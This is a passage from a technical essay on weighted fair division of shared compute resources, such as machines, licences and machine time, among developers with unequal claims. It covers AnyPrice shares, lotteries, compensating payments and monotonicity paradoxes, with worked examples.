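This is 1 for equal weights, 1.07 for weights of 1, 2 and 4, and about 2.5 for nine weights of 1 and one of 100. It never exceeds the square root of the number of agents. They also proved that no method can do much better with only a polynomial number of queries about the agents' valuations. None of these results covers eight linked machines that are worth more together than apart.

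Exact answers are easy to find when each item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent. For example, a developer might only need to say which licences are compatible with its software. Suksompong and Teh give a method that allocates the items one at a time, reassigning earlier ones as needed. Suppose Q holds a licence that P could also use, P has none, and a new licence arrives that only Q can use. Q takes the new licence and passes the old one to P. Each new useful item increases exactly one agent's total by 1 and leaves the other totals unchanged.

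With suitable tie-breaking, the rule also ensures in this case that nobody gains by misreporting their valuation and that an extra item never leaves anyone worse off. Neither property holds for additive valuations in general. In 2023, Viswanathan and Zick showed that the rule's allocation can also be computed quickly for submodular valuations in which each additional item adds either 0 or 1 to the total value. A developer that needs only one of several interchangeable licences has such a valuation.

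## Guaranteed shares, lotteries and compensating payments

A developer joining a shared cluster may want to know the least it can receive, whatever the others want. MWNW does not guarantee such a minimum, and R could receive an old workstation merely because Q had no use for it. A share is a minimum that depends only on an agent's own valuation and its entitlement, bᵢ = wᵢ/W, scaled so that entitlements add up to 1. The simplest is the proportional share, bᵢ · vᵢ(M), but an operator cannot always deliver it in whole machines.

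### Two shares that fail for unequal claims

For n agents with equal claims, the usual substitute is the maximin share. The agent imagines dividing the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Its share is the value of that bundle under the best division it can find:

max over divisions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of the smallest vᵢ(Bⱼ).

If three agents share ten identical machines, the most even division is 3, 3 and 4, so each agent's maximin share is three machines. Even with additive valuations, an operator cannot always give everyone their full maximin share. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) cites a case with four agents and eleven items in which every allocation leaves somebody with at most 20/21 of their maximin share. An allocation that gives everyone at least 7/9 of theirs always exists.

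Suppose two agents with entitlements of 9/10 and 1/10 share the ten machines. Each agent's maximin share is five machines, because the machines are divided into one bundle per agent regardless of entitlements. The first agent should clearly get more than five, and the second is not entitled to that many.

Farhadi and colleagues proposed the weighted maximin share in 2019 to deal with this. Agent i's share is the largest z for which some division among all the actual claimants gives every agent k a bundle that i values at z · bₖ/bᵢ or more. In the ten-machine case, the shares are nine machines and one, as they should be.

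The weighted maximin share can be too small when there are many small claimants. Suppose 101 agents share 100 identical items, and one of them is entitled to 99% of the total. Every division leaves at least one agent with nothing, so z is zero and the largest claimant is guaranteed nothing. If one small claimant withdrew, the largest claimant's share would rise to only one item, because the other 99 agents would each need one. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the weighted maximin share can also be too large, because in some cases every allocation leaves some agent with at most 1/n of its share.

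### The AnyPrice share

Babaioff and colleagues therefore define a share that ignores how the other claims are divided up. Imagine that a single owner holds all the items and wants to keep them. The owner sets a price for each item, with no negative prices and a total of 1. The agent then spends a budget of bᵢ on the best bundle it can afford. The AnyPrice share (APS) is what the agent can secure against the worst possible prices:

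APSᵢ = min over prices p of max { vᵢ(S) : p(S) ≤ bᵢ }.

In their example, an agent with an entitlement of 2/5 values five items at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If each item costs a fifth of its value, the agent can buy items worth exactly 2, so the share is at most 2. It is also at least 2, because the agent can always buy either the best item or two of the items worth 1. If the best item costs more than 2/5, the three items worth 1 cost less than 3/5 in total, so the two cheapest of them cost less than 2/5. The share is therefore 2, which is also the agent's proportional share. If the agent instead had to divide the items into five bundles and take the worst two, it could secure only 1.

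The APS also has an equivalent definition without prices. It is the largest z for which some bundles, each worth at least z to the agent, can be given weights that add up to 1, with no item appearing in bundles whose total weight is above bᵢ. In the example, the bundle containing only the item worth 2 gets a weight of 2/5, and each of the three pairs of items worth 1 gets 1/5.

When machines are identical, the APS is the proportional share rounded down. This gives shares of nine machines and one machine in the ten-machine case, and a share of 99 items for the 99% claimant. P, Q and R would have shares of one, two and five machines out of ten.

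In the workstation example, the weights were 1, 1 and 4, so R's entitlement was 2/3. Whatever the prices, R can afford either both modern machines or one of them and the workstation. Its APS is therefore 1.1, and an operator that honours it cannot leave R with only the workstation. The APS also makes sense for some non-additive valuations. In the earlier example where P and Q shared six licences and Q needed only one, no WEF1 allocation existed. Their AnyPrice shares are two licences for P and any one licence for Q, and it is easy to give both agents their shares.

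However, the APS offers the smallest claimants little protection. When nine developers with weight 1 and one with weight 100 share ten machines, the APS is nine machines for the large developer and zero for each of the others.

### Securing three fifths of it

Two agents with additive valuations can always both receive their full AnyPrice share (APS). Three or more sometimes can't, because the APS is at least as large as the maximin share when claims are equal, and three or more agents can't always all receive their maximin shares. Babaioff and colleagues proved that every agent can receive at least 3/5 of its APS, using a bidding game that an operator could run.

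Agent i starts with a budget of bᵢ. In every round, each agent bids any amount up to what it has left. The highest bidder takes as many of the remaining items as it wants and can afford, paying its bid for each one. The game ends when no items remain.

An agent whose APS is z can follow this strategy:

1. While some remaining item is worth at least 3z/5, bid the whole budget. On winning, take that item.
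2. Otherwise, while the two best remaining items are together worth at least 3z/5, bid half the budget. On winning, take both.
3. Once the two best items are together worth less than 3z/5, bid on the small items one at a time, in proportion to their value.

The agent in the five-item example has z = 2, so it aims for 1.2. It bids 2/5 for the item worth 2. Its rivals have 3/5 between them, and if one of them takes the item, they have at most 1/5 left. The agent then bids 1/5, half its budget. A rival could match that bid and win the tie, but it could then afford only one item. The agent wins the next round and takes the last two items worth 1, reaching its full share of 2.

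In general, the strategy works because rivals have to pay for the damage they do. Once step 3 begins, any bundle on the second definition's list that has lost no items can be split into two parts worth at least 2z/5 each, and a bundle that lost one item in step 2 still contains one such part. The parts have a total weight of 2 at the start. An item lost in step 1 removes at most 2bᵢ of that weight and costs a rival at least bᵢ. An item lost in step 2 removes at most bᵢ and costs at least bᵢ/2. The weight of the surviving parts is therefore always at least twice the money left in the game.

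So when step 3 begins, the agent's fraction of the remaining money, multiplied by its value for the remaining items, is at least 4z/5. Suppose that for each item it now bids a fraction of the money equal to the item's fraction of the value. Rivals who outbid it run out of money at least as fast as the items run out. The agent can fall short of 4z/5 only if it can no longer afford the next item. By then it holds at least two items, each worth at least as much as the one it cannot afford, so it has at least two thirds of 4z/5, or 8z/15. Babaioff and colleagues reach 3z/5 with a more elaborate version of step 3.

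An agent with a larger entitlement can secure more, getting 1/(2 − bᵢ) of its APS whenever that fraction exceeds 3/5. For R, with an entitlement of 4/7, the fraction is 7/10. Computing an agent's exact APS is NP-hard, but the agent can aim for a slightly higher target that is quick to compute, and the 3/5 guarantee holds for that target too.

### Has anyone improved on three fifths?

For additive valuations and arbitrary entitlements, the best known general guarantee still appears to be 3/5 of the APS. Ezra and Garbuz gave it as the known result in September 2026. A month later, Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn reviewed work on the APS in *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees* (2026) and listed no improvement. For n equal claims, the guarantee is 2n/(3n − 1), which is 3/4 for three agents and approaches 2/3 as n grows. For submodular valuations, such as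 those over overlapping datasets, it is 1/3 for any entitlements. No general guarantee can exceed 20/21, because the limit on the maximin share also applies to the APS.

Ezra and Garbuz did show that everyone can have the full APS if all claims are tiny and the operator promises slightly less than it has. If the entitlements add up to at most 1 − ε, it is enough for each to be no larger than

ε² / (2048 · ln(8/ε)).

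With ε = 0.1, the operator bases its promises on 90% of the resource, and no customer may be entitled to more than about one part in 900,000. An API provider with millions of small customers could meet that limit, but P, Q and R could not. The constant could probably be improved, but Ezra and Garbuz proved that, for small ε, capping individual claims at any level above 13ε is not enough.

A developer might also dispute the choice of share. R, which holds more than half of the total claim, could propose a share that gives everything to any agent with more than half and nothing to anyone else. An operator could always honour it, because at most one agent can qualify. Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, let every agent choose its favourite among all the shares that an operator can always honour. They proved that some allocation gives every agent at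 least half of what it chose, and that no larger fraction is always possible. With ten identical machines, R would choose a share worth all ten, Q one worth three and P one worth one. Half of each, rounded up, is five machines for R, two for Q and one for P, which leaves two spare.

### Drawing lots

No allocation of whole machines can give P, Q and R their exact shares of ten, but a lottery can do so on average. Ex ante fairness concerns the values agents can expect before the draw, and ex post fairness concerns the allocation they get after it.

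A lottery that gives all ten machines to one developer, with chances of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, is exactly WEF before the draw. After it, two developers have nothing. Seven tickets can achieve the same averages much more gently:

| Number of tickets | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 1.43 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

*Best of Both Worlds* (Hoefer, Schmalhofer and Varricchio, 2022) gives a method that also works when items differ. Each agent "eats" its favourite remaining item at a speed equal to its weight, and moves on when that item is gone. The fraction of an item that an agent has eaten becomes the agent's chance of receiving it.

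In their example, three agents with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 share four items. The first agent starts on item 1, while the other two both start on item 2, which they prefer. Both items run out after two units of time, since the second and third agents together eat as fast as the first. All three then eat item 3 and finally item 4. The first agent gets all of item 1 and 1/2 of each of items 3 and 4. The second gets 2/3 of item 2 and 1/3 of each of items 3 and 4, and the third gets half as much of each item as the second.

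This is WEF before the draw because each agent always eats the remaining item it likes best. By the time it moves on to a worse item, no other agent can have eaten more of the better ones, relative to weight.

The last step turns these fractions into a lottery over whole items:

| Chance | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | items 1, 4 | item 2 | item 3 |
| 1/6 | items 1, 3 | item 2 | item 4 |
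| 1/3 | items 1, 4 | item 3 | item 2 |
| 1/3 | items 1, 3 | items 2, 4 | nothing |

For any number k, the number of items an agent receives from its k favourites is its average under the lottery, rounded up or down. Hoefer and colleagues proved that every allocation drawn this way satisfies WPROP1 and WEF(1, 1). Under WEF(1, 1), moving one item from the envied agent to the envious one would end any remaining weighted envy between them.

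The third agent may still object to the last row, which leaves it with nothing while the others have two items each. That allocation violates WEF1. With equal weights, a lottery can be envy-free before the draw and envy-free up to one item after it, but unequal weights make this impossible.

Suppose two agents with weights 49 and 51 share two identical machines. WEF before the draw requires the agent with weight 49 to get 0.98 machines on average, so at least 2% of the time it must get none while the other agent gets both. In those cases, WEF(x, y) requires y/49 to be at least (2 − x)/51. As the weights approach equality, this condition approaches x + y ≥ 2, so x and y must both be 1. Therefore, no version of WEF(x, y) stricter than WEF(1, 1) is compatible with exact fairness before the draw.

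Lotteries can also violate guaranteed shares. Suppose the same two agents share one machine, and the larger claimant invokes a share that guarantees the whole machine to whoever holds more than half of the total claim. Any lottery that gives the smaller claimant a chance of getting the machine will sometimes leave the larger one with nothing. Babaioff and Feige proved that this conflict can arise with any number of agents and items. Ezra and Garbuz avoid it when claims are small enough, giving each agent its full proportional share in expectation before the draw and at least a 1 − ε chance of its full APS after it. For ε = 0.1, however, their proof requires claims no larger than about one part in 1.3 billion.

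Another September 2026 result shows why methods for equal claims don't carry over to unequal ones. *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (Feige, 2026) describes a method in which agents come forward in random order. Each may take one large item and leave, and those who remain share the rest by any existing method. This works for equal claims because removing one agent and one item never lowers anyone else's maximin share. But if agents with weights 2, 1 and 1 share two machines, the agent with weight 2 starts with an APS of one machine. If a smaller claimant takes a machine and leaves, that agent is entitled to 2/3 of what remains, which is a single machine with a price of 1, so the agent's APS drops to zero.

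A lottery is easiest to accept when the operator repeats it, since a developer that gets one machine this week may get two next week. When exclusive licences are allocated only once, a developer that loses has no later draws to balance the result, and its average share across the possible outcomes does little to make up for the loss.

### Paying for the difference

Money can remove the remaining envy without any draw. Aziz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Envy-free Allocation with Subsidy*, give each agent a payment pᵢ, which cannot be negative, and add it to the value of its bundle. The outcome is weighted envy-free if

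(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ (vᵢ(Aⱼ) + pⱼ)/wⱼ for every pair of agents i and j.

If P, Q and R have weights 1, 2 and 4, and each of the ten machines is worth 1 to everybody, then giving them 1, 3 and 6 machines leaves P with 1 per unit of weight and the others with 1.5. A payment of 0.5 to P makes them equal. Dividing the machines 2, 3 and 5 would require larger payments, 1 to Q and 3 to R, to match P's 2 per unit of weight.

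The allocation affects the total payment even more when one claim is very large. Suppose again that nine developers with weight 1 and one with weight 100 share ten machines. If the large developer gets all ten, each small one needs a payment of 0.1, or 0.9 in total. If everyone gets one machine, as WEF1 requires, the large developer needs a payment of 99.

Payments cannot remove weighted envy from some allocations. Aziz and colleagues describe a family with a house and a car to divide. The spouse, with weight 1/2, values the house at 100 and the car at 40. One child, with weight 1/4, values them at 70 and 60, and another child with the same weight wants neither. If the spouse gets the house and the first child gets the car, nobody has weighted envy. If the spouse gets both, removing the envy requires a payment of 65 to each child. But if the first child gets the house and the spouse gets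 the car, any payment large enough to satisfy the spouse would make the first child envious.

A general test, which a computer can run quickly, shows whether payments can repair an allocation. An arrow runs from each agent to every other, labelled with the first agent's weighted envy towards the second, which is negative if the first is better off. Panchapakesan and Vaish (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies*, state that payments can repair an allocation exactly when no closed loop of arrows has a positive total. Payments cannot change a loop's total, because whatever they add for an agent on one arrow they subtract on the next. In the failed division, the spouse's envy is 320 and the child's is −160, so the loop's total is 160.

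How much an agent may need depends on how far the valuations differ. If no item is worth more than 1 to anyone and claims are equal, at most 1 per agent is enough for additive valuations. With unequal claims, the amount can grow with the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Aziz and colleagues' bounds give these figures for P, Q and R with ten items:

| Valuations | Most that one agent may need |
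|---|---|
| Additive, and everyone agrees on every item | 1 |
| Additive, with every item worth 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Additive, with identical items that agents value differently | between 8 and 9 |
| Any additive | between 8 and 40 |
| General | 40 |

Payments can also conflict with WEF1. In the earlier example with weights 49 and 51, suppose each of the two machines is worth 1 to the smaller claimant and 2 to the larger. WEF1 requires that each claimant get one machine. The larger claimant then needs a payment of at least 0.082 to stop envying the smaller, but the smaller becomes envious if that payment exceeds 0.041. Paying both doesn't help, because the weighted envy around the loop between them has a positive total.

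The same two machines caused the problem for lotteries, and Panchapakesan and Vaish show that this is no coincidence. Their result covers any requirement that does not depend on the units in which agents report their values. If, for every way of rescaling each agent's values, some allocation meets the requirement and can be repaired by payments, then some lottery is WEF before the draw and always meets the requirement after it. For two agents, the converse also holds.

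The group can fund these payments itself instead of relying on outside money. Charging every agent the same amount per unit of weight lowers both sides of the WEF condition equally, so it creates no envy. In the ten-machine example, P needs a payment of 0.5, so the charge is about 0.07 per unit of weight. After the charge, P receives 0.43, Q pays 0.14 and R pays 0.29.

### Could compute credits replace money?

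Measured in machine time for a week, those amounts give P 72 hours, 24 from Q and 48 from R. But if the developers can transfer hours on this week's machines, the machines are divisible and nobody needs a payment. Credits are useful only if they buy something other than what is being divided, such as time in a later week or on another provider's machines.

To work like money, a credit must add the same amount to every agent's total, whatever else the agent holds. Ordinary compute credits easily fail this test. A credit for older chips is worth nothing to P, whose software runs only on newer ones. A developer that finishes its training run this week may have no use for next week's hours, and a credit that expires is worth less to anyone who cannot schedule work in time. WEF alone does not require a common unit of value, but payments do, as the example of the two agents with weights 49 and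 51 showed.

Credits are much more like money if their holders can sell them at a known price, spend them on many kinds of service and keep them indefinitely. When developers already pay an operator, I think a discount on the next bill would be simpler and harder to dispute.

### What each developer can check

P can check a guaranteed share without knowing anyone else's bundle or valuation. If the operator says P's APS is one machine, it can publish prices at which P's budget buys nothing better, and P can test this by searching for a better bundle within its budget. With ten items, there are only 1,024 bundles to try. In the bidding game, P doesn't need to trust the operator's calculation, because P can secure the guarantee through its own bids as long as the operator enforces the budgets. But P learns nothing about whether Q got more per unit of weight.

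A lottery requires more trust because P cannot tell from one draw whether its chances were right. The operator therefore has to publish the possible allocations and their probabilities in advance, and draw by a method that nobody can influence. Panchapakesan and Vaish prove that n(n − 1) + 1 allocations are always enough to preserve the expected comparisons between n agents, so the list for P, Q and R needs at most seven. Each developer can then use its own valuation to calculate the expected value of its own bundle and of everyone else's.

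With payments, P has to see the bundles and payments of Q and R, but then needs only one division for each developer to confirm that it has no weighted envy. P cannot tell whether R's payment was necessary, because that depends on how much R values the machines, which only R knows. If the developers fund the payments themselves, P helps fund R's payment without being able to check that it was necessary. A provider that keeps its customers' allocations confidential can therefore offer only the guaranteed share in a form that each customer can verify.

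## When more resources or a larger weight leaves a party worse off

A shared cluster changes after its owners agree on a rule. The operator buys machines, new developers join, and existing ones pay for larger claims. Each time, the operator applies the rule again, and a developer can end up worse off for no good reason. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, define three properties that exclude such results:

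- Resource-monotonicity: an extra item never lowers any agent's value. Without it, a developer can lose when the cluster grows.
- Population-monotonicity: an extra agent never raises the value of any existing agent. Without it, a developer can gain when a newcomer joins, while somebody else pays for both of them.
- Weight-monotonicity: a larger weight never lowers the value of the agent that holds it. Without it, a developer can pay for a larger claim and get less.

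These failures also give developers bad incentives. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) recalls the throw-away paradox from 1974, in which an agent does better by discarding some of its own goods. Similarly, a developer that would lose from a larger cluster has a reason to oppose buying a machine or to report a working one as broken.

### Three paradoxes from the US Congress

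Each failure has a name from the division of U.S. House seats among the states. In the Alabama paradox, a state loses a seat because the House has grown. In the new states paradox, seats move between the old states because a new one has joined. In the population paradox, a state loses a seat to another that is growing more slowly. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) dates the Alabama paradox to 1880 and the population paradox to 1900–01, when it involved Virginia and Maine.

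The names are easy to confuse because apportionment and fair division use "population" differently. In apportionment, a state's population is its weight, so the population paradox corresponds to a failure of weight-monotonicity. In fair division, "population" means the number of agents, so a failure of population-monotonicity corresponds to the new states paradox.

Hamilton's method can produce the Alabama paradox. It gives everyone their exact share rounded down, then hands out the remaining items to those with the largest fractions left over. Suppose three developers have weights 3, 3 and 1:

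| Identical machines | Exact shares | Hamilton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29, 4.29, 1.43 | 4, 4, 2 |
| 11 | 4.71, 4.71, 1.57 | 5, 5, 1 |

The smallest developer loses a machine because the cluster gained one. Its exact share rose, but the other two shares rose by more, and their fractional parts overtook its own.

Congress adopted a divisor method in 1941, partly to avoid such results. But Hamilton's method always gives a state its exact share rounded up or down, while a divisor method sometimes doesn't, as Varshney (2026) points out in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible*.

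### How the main rules perform

When items differ, no rule that Chakraborty and colleagues examined has all three properties:

| Rule | Resource | Population | Weight | Fairness guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | no | WEF1, WWEF1 |
| Jefferson | yes | yes | no | WPROP1, WWEF1 |
| Webster, Hill, Dean | yes | yes | no | WWEF1 |
| Quota method | yes | no | no | WPROP1, WWEF1 |
| MWNW | no | no | yes | WWEF1 |

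Hill's and Dean's methods are divisor methods that lie between those of Adams and Jefferson. The quota method is a restricted version of Jefferson's. All the rules are weight-monotone with two agents, so the failures in that column occur only with three or more. MWNW fails the other two tests even when all weights are equal.

The divisor methods pass the first two tests because of how the picking sequence changes when a machine or an agent is added. An extra machine adds one turn at the end of the sequence and leaves the earlier turns in the same order. At each of those earlier turns, the agent can still choose any machine that was available before, and possibly the new one. A new agent takes turns between those of the existing agents, who then have less to choose from and may lose their last turns.

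### A loss from an extra machine

In Chakraborty and colleagues' example for MWNW, two developers have equal weights. We can call them S and T:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to S | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to T | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At first the cluster has only machines 1, 2 and 3. The product of the values is highest, at 10, when S gets machines 1 and 3, worth 5, and T gets machine 2, worth 2. The next best division gives each developer a value of 3, for a product of 9.

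Then the operator buys machine 4. If S keeps machines 1 and 3 and T gets machine 4, their values are 5 and 3, and the product is 15. If S instead gets machines 3 and 4 and T gets machines 1 and 2, both values are 4, and the product is 16. Under MWNW, S therefore loses machine 1 and its value falls from 5 to 4, while T's rises from 2 to 4.

A newcomer can change the allocation in a similar way. Suppose the first developer values four machines at 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the second values them at 1, 2, 1 and 3. With equal weights, the first gets machines 1 and 3 and the second gets machines 2 and 4, so each receives a value of 5. Now a third developer joins with the same weight and values the machines at 2, 1, 1 and 3. MWNW gives the third developer machine 1, the first machines 2 and 3, and the second only machine 4. The first developer's value rises from 5 to 6, and the second's falls from 5 to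 3.

Maximizing the product does ensure that a party is never worse off when its own weight increases. Suppose R's weight rises by d, and compare the old allocation with one that is worse for R. The increase multiplies each allocation's score by R's value for its bundle in that allocation, raised to the power d. This factor is larger for the old allocation, which already scored at least as high, so the worse allocation cannot be chosen.

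This guarantee is modest, because a larger weight may not help either. Under weight-monotonicity, MWNW may still leave R with the old workstation, however large R's weight becomes.

### A larger weight and a worse bundle

Under a picking sequence, a larger weight can be harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues show this with three developers, here called X, Y and Z, who share five machines:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Machine 5 |
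|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to X | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Value to Y | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Value to Z | 0 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose the operator uses Jefferson's method, where the developer with the lowest (t + 1)/w after t picks goes next. Y has a weight of 1.2, Z has a weight of 1, and X's weight rises from 2.2 to 2.5:

| Turn | X has weight 2.2 | X has weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X takes machine 1 | X takes machine 1 |
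| 2 | Y takes machine 2 | X takes machine 2 |
| 3 | X takes machine 3 | Y takes machine 4 |
| 4 | Z takes machine 5 | Z takes machine 3 |
| 5 | X takes machine 4 | X takes machine 5 |
| X's total value | 25 | 19 |

X has three turns in both cases, and the larger weight only brings its second turn forward. X uses that turn to take machine 2, which is worth 1 more to it than machine 3. Y therefore takes machine 4 instead, and Z takes machine 3, which it prefers to machine 5. X is left with machine 5, which is worth nothing to it, instead of machine 4, which is worth 7.

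The same example works for Adams' method, with the same weights, if we add three machines that everyone values at 100, 99 and 98. The developers pick those three machines in the opening round, when each has one turn, and the rest of the sequence is as before. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the methods of Webster, Hill and Dean fail in the same way for some weights.

The chain of displaced choices requires a third developer. With only X and Y, if X moves ahead of Y by one turn, X may take an item that Y wanted, so Y takes something else. From then on, the remaining items are either the same as in the original order or differ by exactly one. If one differs, the item that remains only in the new order is X's favourite among those left, so X cannot end up worse off.

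X could have avoided its loss by taking machine 3 at its second turn. Y would then have taken machine 2 and Z machine 5, and X would have had its original bundle. But X would have had to know what the others wanted and choose a machine it liked less. Brams and Kaplan found in 2004 that a party can do worse with earlier turns even when everyone picks strategically.

If all machines are identical, a larger weight cannot leave a developer worse off under a divisor method, because its number of turns never falls when its weight rises and only that number matters. An operator therefore needs to consider this problem only if it rents out different kinds of machines, such as a mixture of old and new chips.

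### The price of staying close to exact shares

The quota method is designed to keep every developer's number of items within the rounding limits. It works like Jefferson's method, except that a developer has to wait if another turn would give it more than its exact share of the turns so far, rounded up.

That restriction makes the method fail population-monotonicity. In an example by Chakraborty and colleagues, one developer has weight 3, three others have weight 1 each, and there are three items. The large developer values items 1, 2 and 3 at 2, 1 and 0, and the small ones want only item 2. The large developer picks first and takes item 1. It then has to wait while a small developer takes item 2, so it is left with item 3, which it values at 0.

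Now a developer with weight 2 joins and wants only item 3. Because of its larger weight, it takes the small developer's turn and picks item 3. The small developer, which previously got one item, now gets none. This leaves item 2 for the large developer, whose total value rises from 2 to 3.

A better design cannot fully remove this conflict, even for identical items. Varshney considers rules that always respect the rounding limits and, even when the number of items changes, never move an item from one agent to another unless the first agent's weight has fallen or the second's has risen. Webster's method meets both conditions for three agents, such as P, Q and R, but Varshney proved that no deterministic rule meets both for four.

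The proof starts with three machines and four agents with weights 1, 1, 1 and 6. The large agent's exact share is two machines, so one of the small agents gets the third. Suppose it is the first small agent. If the cluster grows to eight machines and the largest weight rises to 9, each small agent's exact share is 2/3 of a machine, and two of them must get one machine each. The first small agent must be one of the two, because otherwise a machine would move from it to another small agent although neither weight had changed. The other machine can go to either of the remaining small agents.

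Varshney sets up three such choices, A, B and C, and links them through clusters of five and ten machines. Avoiding the forbidden moves would require A to match B and B to match C, but A to differ from C, which is impossible. The result depends on comparing clusters of different sizes. Whether a rule could satisfy both conditions for four agents with a fixed number of machines still appears to be open.

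Drawing lots between several rules doesn't help if each of them has to meet both conditions, because no such rule exists. An operator with four or more customers therefore has to violate one of the conditions at least some of the time. I think occasional departures from the rounding limits are easier to defend, since a customer has no reason to complain about getting 8 machines for an exact share of 6.9, but does have reason to complain about losing a machine to another customer whose claim hasn't grown.

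### Why divisible time removes the problem

MWNW hurt S because a whole machine is a large thing to move. If the same developers can divide each machine's time, the result is different:

| | S and T with three machines | S and T with four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines | 5 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Divisible time | 4 and 2.67 | 5 and 3.33 |

If machine time can be divided, S's share of machine 1 still falls from two thirds to one third when the operator buys machine 4, but machine 4 more than makes up for the loss. Both developers gain 25%.

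Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that maximum Nash welfare is both resource- and population-monotone when resources are divisible, valuations are additive and weights are equal. Suppose an agent lost when the pool grew. Then some agent S that lost must have given up a piece to some agent T that gained. We can return that piece to S, stopping early if either agent reaches its old value. Nash welfare depends on percentage changes in value, so S's gain counts for more now that S is poorer, and T's loss counts for less now that T is richer. The piece already counted for at least as much with S as with T in the old division, so returning it cannot lower Nash welfare. We can repeat this until nobody has lost.

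If machines can't be split, it may not be possible to give S just enough to restore its old value of 5. Returning machine 1 to S would raise S's value from 4 to 7 and cut T's from 4 to 2.

We can extend the result to unequal weights by treating an agent with weight 4 as four clones with equal claims, as in cake cutting. If no clone loses from a larger pool, neither does the agent. The argument for weight-monotonicity doesn't require indivisible items. MWNW therefore passes all three tests, and is also WEF, for machine-hours or API tokens that an operator can divide freely. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai mention a similar resource, priority access time for an internet provider's customers.

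Even when a resource is divisible, some division rules can leave a party worse off when there is more to share. Suppose P and Q have equal weights and share 70 hours by letting P cut the schedule in two and Q choose a part. P values all hours equally and cuts after hour 35. Q needs only hours 36 to 43, so it takes the second part and gets all eight. If the schedule grows to 80 hours, P cuts after hour 40, which splits Q's eight hours into five and three, so Q gets at most five. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai give a similar example with a riverbank and find the same weakness in all the classic cake-cutting procedures they checked.

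They also describe a repair for two agents. Each agent marks the point that splits the schedule into two halves it values equally, and the agent with the later mark cuts the schedule. Q then gets four of its hours in the shorter schedule and five in the longer one, while P goes from 39 hours to 40.

The problem returns for jobs that can't pause and need their time in one continuous block. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) shows that if every agent must get a single connected piece, no rule that guarantees proportionality and Pareto optimality can be resource-monotone or population-monotone. An operator that can suspend and resume jobs therefore has a fairness reason to do so, as well as the usual efficiency reasons.

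### When every item adds either nothing or one

MWNW also passes all three tests for indivisible items when valuations are matroid-rank, meaning that each added item raises a bundle's value by either 0 or 1, and never by more than it would raise the value of any part of that bundle. The valuations of P and Q for six interchangeable licences were matroid-rank, since P could use all of them and Q needed only one. MWNW gives Q one licence and P five. If a seventh arrives, P gets it. If a newcomer needs one of the original six, P gives one up. If Q's weight rises to 100, the allocation stays the same.

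Suksompong and Teh (2023) proved in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* that this holds in general, provided the rule breaks ties in a fixed way and never gives a party an item that adds no value to its bundle. Under the same conditions, developers cannot gain by misreporting their valuations.

The reason is similar to the one for divisible time. When values change only in steps of one, a correction can be exactly the right size. If an extra item lowered S's value by one unit and raised T's by one, a chain of exchanges could return exactly one unit to S without affecting anyone else.

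Suksompong and Teh's result covers every rule that maximizes a weighted sum of the same concave function of each agent's value, so each further unit of value counts for no more than the last. These rules include the one based on harmonic numbers, which they consider arguably a stronger candidate than MWNW because it has better fairness guarantees. For two agents and items worth 0 or 1, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) instead uses resource-monotonicity as one of the conditions that single out maximum Nash welfare.

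Suksompong and Teh's examples are university course places and public housing. Among shared AI resources, software licences fit well, and so do test slots that either suit a developer's schedule or don't. Datasets fit only if each one either adds something a developer needs or adds nothing, and if all useful additions count the same. Machines of different speeds don't fit, and neither do eight linked machines that are useless separately.

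### Is there a rule that passes every test?

A rule can easily pass the three monotonicity tests if it doesn't have to be fair. An operator could always give everything to the same developer, or ignore the weights and let everyone take turns in a fixed order. The question is whether a rule can pass all three tests and also guarantee WWEF1, the weakest of the envy conditions in the table.

The five divisor methods in the table do so for two agents with additive valuations. Suksompong listed the question for three or more agents as open in January 2025, and it still appeared to be open in November 2026. Varshney's theorem doesn't settle it, because WWEF1 does not require an allocation to respect the rounding limits. Requiring Pareto optimality as well makes the problem harder. In 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues knew of no rule that combined Pareto optimality with envy-freeness up to one item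 and either resource- or population-monotonicity, even for equal weights.

Operators who allocate whole machines of different kinds therefore have to decide which changes they expect most. A picking sequence is safer if the cluster grows often and new developers keep joining. It is riskier if developers regularly pay to increase their weights, since a customer who upgrades and gets a worse bundle will probably want a refund. MWNW avoids that complaint, but an operator that uses it may have to explain to a developer like S why adding a machine left S worse off.

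Differences in machine size can also matter. *Apportionment with Weighted Seats* (2024) adapts the methods of Adams and Jefferson to seats of unequal value, and finds that under the adapted versions an extra seat can leave a party worse off. Ordinary picking sequences avoid this because they count turns, regardless of what each turn was worth. An operator that tries to improve on them by counting the capacity each developer has received should check whether an extra machine could now leave a developer worse off.

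## Misreporting needs, splitting identities and merging

An operator has to rely on developers to report how much a machine is worth to them, and an account name may not show who is behind the account. A developer can exploit this by exaggerating or hiding its needs, posing as several parties, or joining with others to appear as fewer parties.

### Why strategyproof rules are rarely fair

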